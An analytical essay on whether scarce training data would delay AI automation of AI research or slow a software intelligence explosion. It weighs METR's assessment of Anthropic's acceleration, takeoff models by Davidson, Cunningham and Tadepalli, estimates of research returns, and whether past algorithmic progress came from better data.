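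Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also warn that a model can do well on benchmarks without making real work more productive. Neither point shows that a shortage of data is the cause. GPT-6 could be failing at debugging because there are too few records of how researchers track down faults, or because it is unreliable over long tasks.

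### An outside assessment of Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside researchers extensive access to its private data. They spent 11 weeks on the work, according to the Indian Express, and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

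METR also looked for limits that could stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would significantly obstruct further progress over the next 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this conclusion in his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR's finding is the most direct public evidence against an imminent data wall, because METR could examine internal figures on pretraining, RL and data efficiency.

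METR had little confidence in this conclusion, however, and said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Even if nothing significantly obstructs progress for a year, a data shortage could begin later, when the easily scored parts of research are already automated.

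The measured gains are also in areas where data is least likely to be scarce. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR's central estimate concerns "well-specified tasks", and AI has sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a summary of the findings that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that by default development could accelerate further (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

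The Indian Express says staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's overall pace has only about doubled. Some of the gap is probably exaggeration. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The rest of the gap may come from work that AI has not sped up, such as waiting for experiments or deciding what to try. The public figures don't show how much each contributes.

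Davidson guessed that overall AI progress would roughly double at parity. Anthropic seems to have reached a doubling while people still direct most of the research. The simplest explanation is that assistance alone can double the pace. In that case, a company can gain a great deal from automation before its AIs learn the skills for which data is scarce, and a faster pace is not a reliable sign that parity is near.

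Some forecasters nevertheless extend the recent trends to full automation. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's index and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. These projections assume that AI will take over the remaining human work as readily as it took over the first quarter, but the remaining work will be harder if companies automated the data-rich tasks first.

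### Evidence that would identify data as the limit

A slowdown before parity would not by itself show that data was responsible, since a chip shortage could look the same to outsiders. Comparing tasks would give better evidence. If data is the limiting input, successive models should keep improving at work with plentiful records, such as writing experiment code, but stall at work with few, such as choosing experiments. Anthropic could publish its index separately for each type of task, using a catalogue like Epoch AI's. This pattern would still be ambiguous, because tasks with few records also tend to be long and hard to score, which could explain the stall instead.

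An experiment could separate these explanations. A company could give two copies of a model the same amount of additional training, one on its existing data and the other on new records of research decisions. It would then have both copies choose experiments for a project neither had seen, and run those experiments to see which choices were better. If the copy trained on the new records improved greatly and the other did not match it, a shortage of data would be limiting the model's ability to choose experiments. If neither copy improved, the cause would probably be something else, perhaps the training method.

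A similar experiment could test generalisation. Developers would train a model with RL on many kinds of research task but leave some out, such as diagnosing a failed training run. If the model improved strongly on the omitted tasks, companies would not need to build environments for every part of the job. If it improved only on the tasks it had practised, Davidson's condition for a significant delay would hold, and the length of the delay would depend on how fast companies could build the remaining environments.

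Companies' behaviour could provide a clue before anyone publishes such results. A company that believed data was its main constraint would take some of its best researchers off their projects to record and explain their decisions, even if this slowed its research that year. Buying more data would be weaker evidence, because extra data can be worth buying even when a shortage of chips constrains the company more.

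## How a delay before automation changes the speed after it

The claim that a data wall "only delays" human-level AI assumes that takeoff would be equally fast whenever it started. If so, the delay would shift the curve of AI capabilities over time to the right without changing its shape.

A data shortage would delay takeoff without changing its speed only in a special case. Suppose AI would reach parity with humans in 2030 if data were plentiful, but in 2032 if data were scarce. The two takeoffs would be identical only if the later one started with the same chips, algorithms, training data and research staff as the earlier one, and nothing else that affects the speed of AI progress had changed during the delay. But companies would keep buying chips, doing research and collecting data during those two years, which would change how fast AI improved after parity.

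### Two more years of chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the 2032 world would have about 11 times as much computing power after two years of growth (3.3 × 3.3). That figure may be too high, because growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, it would be about 6 times as large after two years.

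Forecasters have long argued that accumulated hardware would make a late takeoff faster. Anders Sandberg set out the reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will need almost all the computing power its builders can afford. They can run few copies of it, so takeoff can go no faster than the growth of hardware. If software is the main obstacle, computers keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find those ideas, they can run many copies of the AI immediately. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

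A data shortage would have the same effect as missing software in this argument, because chips could pile up while companies looked for a way around it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes a similar argument from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI is more likely to take off slowly if it arrives soon, because there will be less of a "compute overhang" (computing power that has built up before AI can make full use of it).

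However, 11 times as many chips would not mean 11 times as much AI research labour at parity. Part of the effect of the extra chips would be to shorten the delay, because a company could reach parity with more AIs that were individually worse. Davidson estimated a similar effect in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). If nobody could train human-level AI by about 2035, he wrote, there would be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing AI. Companies could use this computing power to get better results from weaker systems, for example by keeping the best of many attempts. On his best guess of how much training human-level AI needs, he thought this could easily bring it forward by about five years.

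The extra chips might also never be built. Sandberg could assume hardware would keep improving because Moore's law (the steady fall in the cost of computing) did not depend on AI. Companies now buy chips specifically for AI, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' spending depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. If a data wall made new models disappointing, investors might cut back. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, describes a future in which companies don't fully automate AI research until 2035, and suggests that a brief "AI winter" might come first, after current methods reach their limits.

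### Two more years of research

Companies would also spend the delay improving their software, which could make the later takeoff slower because the improvements left in 2032 would be harder to find. Some gains also have a fixed limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run a model on a chip. If these already achieve half of the possible efficiency, nobody can improve them more than twofold. This work is well specified and easy to check, so AI assistants may complete much of it before they can match human researchers.

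The net effect depends on whether research effort grows faster or slower than the difficulty of finding improvements. In a rough calibration of their model, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort (staff and computing power combined) both triple every year. If this continued throughout the delay and r were 1, then after two years companies would put nine times as much effort into research, but each further doubling of efficiency would take nine times as much research. Software would therefore improve at the same pace as in the 2030 world. AIs at parity would speed it up by about the same factor in both worlds, because parity is defined by comparing a company's AIs with its own staff.

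Other assumptions give very different results. The figures in this table are illustrative, and all of them are multiples of the 2030 world's values.

| During the two-year delay | Research effort at parity | Research needed for the next doubling | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stands still | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chips and staff grow, but the companies use them for research only after parity | 9 | 1 | 9 |
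| Research effort and software both keep tripling each year | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Research continues, but at a constant level of effort | 1 | about 3 | about one third |

The last row assumes that investment stalls when the delay begins. If effort has been tripling every year until then, all past research adds up to about eleven months' work at the current level. Two more years at that level would roughly triple the total, and if r is 1, the next doubling would take about three times as much research as before the delay.

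AI companies have mostly behaved as in the third row. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10 per cent for final training runs. Companies that behave like this use their chips to find improvements now instead of saving them for takeoff, which leaves fewer improvements to find later. The second row is more plausible for chips that serve customers, which a company could switch to research once its AIs were good enough to use them.

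Research during the delay also brings software closer to its limits. Davidson and Thomas Houlden model the distance to those limits separately from the initial speed-up in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a software explosion could deliver about four jumps in capability, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If companies had made one of those jumps during the delay, only three would remain. Takeoff could then begin just as fast but would stop sooner, unless more or better chips kept it going.

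### How the companies overcame the shortage

Companies in the 2032 world might have reached parity by finding training methods that need much less data. A data shortage would give them a strong reason to look for such methods, which they might never have done if data were plentiful. Their AIs would then start takeoff better able to learn techniques that have few examples. This would probably speed up AI research, and AI would later learn other jobs from fewer examples.

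It is unclear how strongly scarcity produces this kind of progress. Davidson writes in the Forethought essay that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of training has improved over time. If AI takes a decade to match people and a new paradigm arrives first, he is less confident that it will still need far more data than they do. A two-year delay leaves little time for a new paradigm to arrive.

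Alternatively, the companies might have overcome the shortage by building tasks one at a time, covering AI research with thousands of RL environments and recordings of experts. Their AIs would then have learned their skills from material that people had designed around existing methods. As the AIs invented new methods, this material would become less useful, and the AIs would be worse at using their own inventions. Davidson calls this loss of capability the paradigm tax.

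AIs in the 2030 world would also have learned mostly from human data, so they would face the same penalty. The later takeoff would be slower only if AIs trained on separately built tasks transferred their skills to new methods less well than AIs trained on plentiful, varied data. That seems likely, but after two years of building tasks, a company would also have tools and staff for building more. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design future RL environments. If it does, the company could replace outdated tasks much faster than it built the originals.

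### What happened in 2025 and 2026

When gains from pretraining slowed, some of the improvement came from RL instead. Overall progress continued, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which use RL to learn to work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Under the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points.

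Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the pace of progress rose by 90 per cent in April 2024, so the earlier pace must have been only 7 or 8 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, and linked it to reasoning models. Any prediction that a shortage of web text would slow AI progress as a whole by 2026 was therefore wrong.

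Davidson's view that the data shortage slowed progress in 2025 is a judgement, because the index cannot show how fast AI would have improved with more data. Companies might have developed reasoning models just as soon if text had been plentiful. The extra text would then have added to the gains from RL, and the index would have risen by more than 14 points a year. But if companies turned to RL because pretraining was disappointing, more text would have led them to work less on RL, and the total gain might have been similar.

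Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year, a little less than the whole field gained before the acceleration. A shortage of pretraining data could explain the slower gains, but so could companies moving much of their effort to reasoning models. Reasoning models also benefit from better pretraining, so the 8-point gap between the two kinds of model does not measure the contribution of RL.

Part of the gain from RL may be temporary. When RL used only a small share of computing power, companies could scale up RL much faster than they could buy chips. *METR time horizons*, a post on the length of the tasks AI can complete, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The index showed no such slowdown up to September 2026. If the slowdown comes before parity, RL will have shortened the delay, but companies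 will have used up this source of rapid growth before takeoff begins.

### Late arrival as a sign of difficulty

Some published arguments about arrival dates and takeoff speed instead address what people should expect if human-level AI turns out to arrive late, whatever the reason.

Davidson's 2023 model defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks (weighted by value) to AI that could do all of them. If the difficulty of human-level AI stays fixed, making takeoff two years shorter delays human-level AI by three years, because AI reaches the 20 per cent level later and has less time to speed up research before human-level AI arrives. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* reaches the same conclusion without the numbers.

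This does not show that a three-year data delay would make takeoff two years shorter. In the model, human-level AI arrives late because useful AI starts late, but a data shortage could delay it in other ways. If data were scarce only for the hardest skills, such as research taste, AI would be able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks on time but 100 per cent late, and takeoff by Davidson's definition would be longer. His definition also covers mostly the period before human-level AI. He guessed that superintelligence would follow within a year, but he wrote in the full report for Open Philanthropy, the funder where he then worked, that this later period was not its focus.

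When the difficulty of human-level AI is allowed to vary, the relationship tends to reverse, and a later arrival goes with a slower takeoff. Davidson found that the easier human-level AI is to develop, the faster takeoff will be. Forethought's 2026 note argues that a later arrival probably means a slower takeoff, because if each improvement in AI is hard, expensive or slow, AI will take longer to reach human level and to move beyond it. The note adds that companies are likely to automate the fastest feedback loops first. Software is the fastest, so a later takeoff is more likely to depend on the slower loops of chip design and chip production. But the note compares automation in 2027 with automation in 2035 and 2045, so its point about feedback loops has little bearing on a two-year delay.

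Sandberg and Forethought reach opposite conclusions largely because they imagine different obstacles. Sandberg had in mind a few missing insights, which stop being an obstacle once somebody has them. Forethought's note describes a difficulty that affects every improvement, before and after human-level AI. A data shortage could be either kind of obstacle. If companies get past it by finding a method that learns from little data, Sandberg's argument applies, and any unused chips would make takeoff faster. If they have to collect new data for each new skill, the work that delayed human-level AI will also slow takeoff, unless AIs can do it much faster than people did.

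## Whether the software loop needs new data

A software intelligence explosion would happen quickly, and people could not produce much new data in a few months. Some sceptics conclude that such an explosion could not happen at all. They argue that progress so far has relied on exponential growth in training data, and that this growth can't continue, let alone speed up.

Davidson's main reply in the Forethought essay is that the loop doesn't need a growing supply of data. Forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate software progress, which he describes as getting the same capability from less compute and data. If AIs keep finding such improvements, a company can train better and better models on the dataset it already has.

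### Running the loop on a fixed dataset

Davidson accepts that researchers found past improvements by running exponentially more experiments, and that this took exponentially more compute, because a chip that is busy with one experiment can't run another. He doesn't accept that it also took exponentially more data, as a sceptic could argue, because many experiments can use the same data at once.

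Some experiments do need new data, such as a test of whether practice on a new kind of task improves a model's debugging. The company has an advantage here because the job it wants its AIs to learn is its own research. Davidson points out that the company can watch its AIs work, study their mistakes, and write tests and training tasks to correct them.

His claim that software progress reduces the need for data is less well supported. Researchers usually measure software progress by the training compute it saves, and an improvement can save compute without saving any data. The 2022 Chinchilla study, the source of the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, showed that developers had been training overly large models on too little text. Following the rule gave them a better model for the same compute but required more text.

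Forecasts such as the one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also count better data as software, so they assume that data will keep improving even if the amount stops growing. Davidson agrees that the loop relies on improving data quality, so his reply covers only quantity. The strength of that reply therefore depends partly on how much past software progress came from better data.

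### Cheaper copies and smarter models

Software research can make an existing model cheaper to run or produce a smarter one. Making a model cheaper to run requires no new data. If engineers rewrite the low-level programs that run a model so that it works twice as fast, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers without the model learning anything new. A smarter model may need data on the skills that the old one lacked.

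The simplest argument for a software explosion assumes that AIs can already do every part of the research, so software progress only has to let more copies run on the same compute. If r is above 1 and nothing else limits progress, research accelerates even if the AIs never become more skilled.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that adding researchers can't always make up for lower ability. A model that counts only the total amount of research labour implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

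He instead treats research as a large set of tasks that are all necessary. "Capability" is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" is the research output from each unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

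This model shows what would happen if missing data stopped AI from learning any more research tasks. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. Above 1, the inputs replace each other fairly well. Below 1, a shortage of either holds back the total. If AI can do a share α of the work and the elasticity between tasks is σ, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise research capacity above

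(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could do alone.

Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. At that value, the limit would be about 6 times the human level if AI could do half the work, and about 370 times if it could do 90 per cent. With no substitution (σ = 0), the limits would be 2 times and 10 times. A permanent gap in the data would therefore eventually stop the acceleration, but research might become much faster first if the gap were small.

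Tadepalli estimates how fast capability is improving from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the improvement due to growing compute, he gets a capability return of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Like r, each has to exceed 1, and both did in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

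Tadepalli's model does not include data as an input, but his estimates suggest that a data shortage would have to cut the capability return by about 70 per cent to bring it below 1, or by half if the true value is the simulations' median of 2.01. The efficiency return would need to fall by only 6 or 7 per cent to drop below 1.

A data shortage could affect both returns. Tadepalli counts doing a familiar task better as an efficiency gain, and that may require better training data. In his model, a small loss of this kind could be enough to prevent an explosion, even if AIs were still learning new tasks quickly.

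His capability estimate may also be too optimistic about skills with little training data, because it assumes that AI masters shorter tasks before longer ones. An expert may need only a few minutes to choose the next experiment, but if there are few records of such choices, AI could master this skill later than programming tasks that take people much longer.

### The loop in elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues include data explicitly. In their model, algorithmic efficiency (A), training compute and data (D) together determine AI capability (C), and more capable AI finds improvements to A faster. With compute and the human workforce fixed, progress in algorithms accelerates if

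ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and ε(Y, X) is the elasticity of Y with respect to X. The first term describes how past improvements directly affect the search for new ones, and the product describes the route through more capable AI. The sum has to exceed 1 because A itself is growing. If A is 1 per cent larger, Ȧ has to be more than 1 per cent larger for the growth rate to rise.

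Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent. The sum is 0.4 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2, so progress accelerates. The condition has no term for data, but if scarce data halved the effect of algorithms on capability, the sum would fall to 0.8, the condition would no longer hold, and progress would slow down.

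To calibrate the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three numbers, one of which is r. They set r to 1 and measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For acceleration to sustain itself, these points must at least double research effort, so each point, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

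Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. From this they estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by slightly less than half, so the loop would speed up research but not keep accelerating it.

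Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain. If the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4 per cent. But the effect may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, each of those would have been worth 19 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect is growing.

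The calibration also leaves out data, which is the larger problem for this question. It assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does, and estimates the effect of compute by comparing existing models. Models trained with more compute have usually had more data too, so part of the 4.5 points may come from the extra data. A company using a fixed dataset would not get that part. If its gain were half as large, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 30 per cent.

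Cunningham and colleagues also assume that the effect of algorithms on capability stays constant. Their evidence is that capability has risen steadily with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. Datasets were growing during most of that rise, so it is weak evidence about what happens when they stop growing.

In an extended version of the model, more capable AI earns more money, which buys data that makes the next AI more capable. This could raise capability even without better algorithms. But the authors expect such economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and they found very few estimates of what AI companies spend on data. The purchased data could add little to a software explosion lasting a few months, but much more to one lasting several years.

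### Estimates of r and their limits

The calibration also depends heavily on r. In a post for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for several areas of AI. Their central estimates are 1.89 for language models (interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). If Cunningham and colleagues had used 1.89 instead of 1, the gain needed per index point would have been about 8 per cent, slightly below their estimate of 9 per cent. This would have reversed their conclusion that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

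Ho and Whitfill got these values by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, their measure of research effort. That measure leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections used in language models, which owe much to work on computer vision.

They also tried a method based on OpenAI's spending and staff. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. With growth in natural logarithms and a weight of about two thirds on compute, r is

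1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is almost exactly the threshold. The method ignores academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly, in which case the true r would be higher.

Other problems are harder to correct. The standard model places no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, so it implies that an infinite number of them could make infinite progress in five minutes. It also usually represents better AI as more AI workers, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers would match one who is twice as intelligent.

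The estimates also come from years in which companies were buying more chips for experiments. If extra labour can only partly replace those chips, r must be adjusted for a software loop in which the number of chips is fixed. In the simplest adjustment, Ho and Whitfill put two thirds of the weight on compute, which divides their estimates by three. The estimate for language models then falls to 0.63, and all the others are also below 1.

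It is unclear whether such a large cut is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how well labour and compute replace each other in AI research, based on how the ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. It used 27 annual observations from four companies. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58 if total research compute is what matters, which suggests that labour can replace compute easily. But the estimate was close to zero if research requires experiments nearly as large as the biggest models.

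Data does not limit research in the same way, because experiments can share it. But the estimates of r come from a period when training datasets were also growing. In the Forethought essay, Davidson discusses the related problem that some new algorithms work better with more training compute and data. Algorithmic progress might therefore be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve r and could easily prevent a software explosion.

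The problem could be much worse. Tadepalli describes work by Gundlach and colleagues, who explained a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and found that only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the scale of training.

Davidson calls this a compute bottleneck, because training compute can't grow much in a software explosion, however much data a company has. That seems right, since a company with fixed compute could use much more data only by training a smaller model. But the same evidence weakens the claim that past software progress shows what a loop on fixed data can do, because researchers made most of that progress while compute and data were both increasing.

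Past researchers may have favoured algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AIs restricted to a fixed amount of compute might instead develop methods that make better use of small training runs. Similarly, AIs with a fixed dataset would have reason to look for algorithms that learn more from it. How well this would work depends on how far better algorithms can replace data.

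### When algorithms can replace data

A small example shows how much depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between algorithms and data. Suppose that capability depends equally on algorithms and data, and that compute is fixed:

C = (½A^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes C = √(A × D). Both inputs start at 1, so capability also starts at 1. The company then improves its algorithms a hundredfold without getting any more data.

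| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Capability when A = 100 and D = 1 | Ceiling on capability | Gain in capability from a further 1% improvement in algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.3 | none | 0.91% |
| 1 | 10 | none | 0.50% |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.01% |

In every row, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms initially raises capability by 0.5 per cent. This effect is the term ε(C, A) in the condition for acceleration. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the effect has almost disappeared by the time A reaches 100, so the route through more capable AI would contribute almost nothing. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, the effect stays at 0.5 per cent, and the fixed dataset does not weaken the loop over time.

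A limit set by data could allow a large software explosion before stopping it, just as a limit set by compute could. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson found that if the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That speed-up would still compress decades of progress into a year or so.

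The table assumes better algorithms can't make the data more useful. Suppose a better algorithm learns more from each example, so that effective data is A × D. When A rises to 100, effective data also rises to 100, and capability reaches 100 whatever the elasticity. The ceiling disappears because effective data grows as fast as algorithms improve.

Progress could continue even if algorithms stretched data less than this, because improvements would keep raising the limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold improvement that made the data only ten times as useful would raise capability to 18, compared with 1.98 in the table.

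Stretching the data tenfold might even remove the shortage, because the optimal amount of data grows only with the square root of compute. If improvements act like extra compute and compute efficiency triples every year, the company would need to get about 1.7 times as much out of its data each year. That is much easier than tripling it, though nobody knows whether past progress has been that fast.

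Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Anson Ho and others argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it has the same effect as having more data. If this is true and continues, data should not become a bottleneck. But Ho and others studied language models from 2012 to 2023, when datasets were growing quickly, so they had to use statistics to separate the effect of algorithms from that of growth in data and compute. This is less convincing than an experiment that changes the algorithm and keeps the data fixed.

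### A perfect learning algorithm

The limit of this process is a perfect learning algorithm, which would learn everything that can be learned from a dataset. Such an algorithm might reach superintelligence on existing data, but finding it might require new data.

The existing data may well be enough for AI research. In the Forethought essay, Davidson treats people as proof that an algorithm can learn from far less data than today's models need, so existing text and code probably contain far more than current algorithms learn from them. AIs could discover some of the facts missing from that data by running experiments. No person has reached superintelligence, so the comparison with people does not show that the data is sufficient for it, but it does suggest that current models are far from the limit of what can be learned from existing data.

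Finding such an algorithm without new data could be harder than using it. To test whether a candidate learns well, researchers need tasks on which they can recognise success. If all their tests were in programming and mathematics, they might choose an algorithm that learns those subjects efficiently but is no better at learning research judgement. Evolution needed the lives of an enormous number of animals to produce human learning, so the human example does not clearly show that such an algorithm can be found without new data.

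Researchers could get many of the tests of new algorithms they need from data they already have. For example, they could remove almost everything about one programming language from a training dataset, then measure how many examples a new algorithm needs to learn it. They could repeat this with thousands of subjects. The tests would become less informative as researchers adapted their algorithms to them, but AIs could keep choosing new subjects to remove.

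This method does not work for skills that no dataset demonstrates, because researchers have no data to hide. They are therefore most likely to need new data for skills such as choosing a long research programme, where examples are few and results take months. But the loop could probably start without that data. A new algorithm could make AIs better at programming experiments before anyone knew whether it also improved their judgement, and those AIs could help find the next algorithm.

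### Measuring substitution

The most useful measurement would be how much newer algorithms improve capability when the dataset stays the same. A company could train models with algorithms from 2022, 2024 and 2026 on the same data, using several amounts of compute, and repeat the comparison with a larger dataset. If the newer algorithms learned more from the same data, they would keep their lead on the smaller dataset as compute increased. If they mainly saved compute, their lead would shrink as all the models approached a similar limit.

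Ho and Whitfill favour experiments like this because researchers can control which algorithms and data they use. They also warn that small experiments may not predict results at the largest scale, and only a few companies can afford to run large ones. Because so many past improvements depended on scale, researchers who test only small models might seriously underestimate how much new algorithms can do with a frontier company's dataset.

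Spending figures would be easier to collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on data, and suggest that outsiders could make partial estimates using information from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Economists could then adapt Whitfill and Wu's method to check whether companies spend more on algorithms when data becomes expensive. But Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers for compute depending on one assumption, so a controlled experiment would be much more convincing.

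Researchers could also use the experiment to test the forecasts directly, by estimating the yearly gain in software efficiency from models trained on the same data and then recalculating r. If the gain were close to the threefold rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume, past growth in data would not have inflated r much. If it were only about 1.7-fold a year, r would be half as large, and a value of 1.89 would fall to just below 1.

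## How much past software progress came from better data

People who forecast a software explosion often call the trend they extrapolate "algorithmic progress". In the Forethought essay, Davidson puts the phrase in scare quotes because he thinks a large fraction of the measured gains may have come from better data. If he is right, a software feedback loop could still depend on better data even if it doesn't need more.

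Data's share of past progress could have a large effect on the forecasts. Suppose companies cut the compute needed to reach a given test score a hundredfold, and better algorithms and better data each contributed a factor of ten. Each then accounts for half of the doublings in efficiency. If data stopped improving, the same research effort would produce only half as many doublings, so r would be half as large.

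### How fast software has improved

Several forecasts use a rate of software progress of about threefold a year, which comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to test results for 231 language models, using each model's size, dataset size and publication date. In the formula, the effective size of the model and of the dataset can grow every year even if the real sizes stay the same. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months.

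Later estimates are mostly higher. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, reviewed them in a newsletter post for Epoch AI. In 2025, he and other colleagues estimated sixfold a year with their main method, and 10-fold and 20-fold with two alternatives. Another 2025 analysis had a median of 16-fold, while a third found threefold, as the original study had. These estimates mainly concern pretraining. Ho's own best guess, which includes later stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

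The estimates vary so much because researchers have few models to compare and often don't know how much compute went into them. One method is to compare models with similar scores and measure how fast their training compute falls over time, but this can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million.

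Statistical models like the one in the 2024 study use more of the evidence but require stronger assumptions. Ho now says his study wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower than the estimate.

Direct comparisons still suggest progress has been fast. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies a two- to fivefold gain each year. Part of the gain may come from training models on material that resembles the tests, which would make software progress look faster than it is on other work.

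### Millidge's case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call "algorithmic" progress came from better data. Millidge thinks they should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic".

Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3. He considers their architectures and training methods practically identical, and attributes Qwen3's vastly better performance to its data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure.

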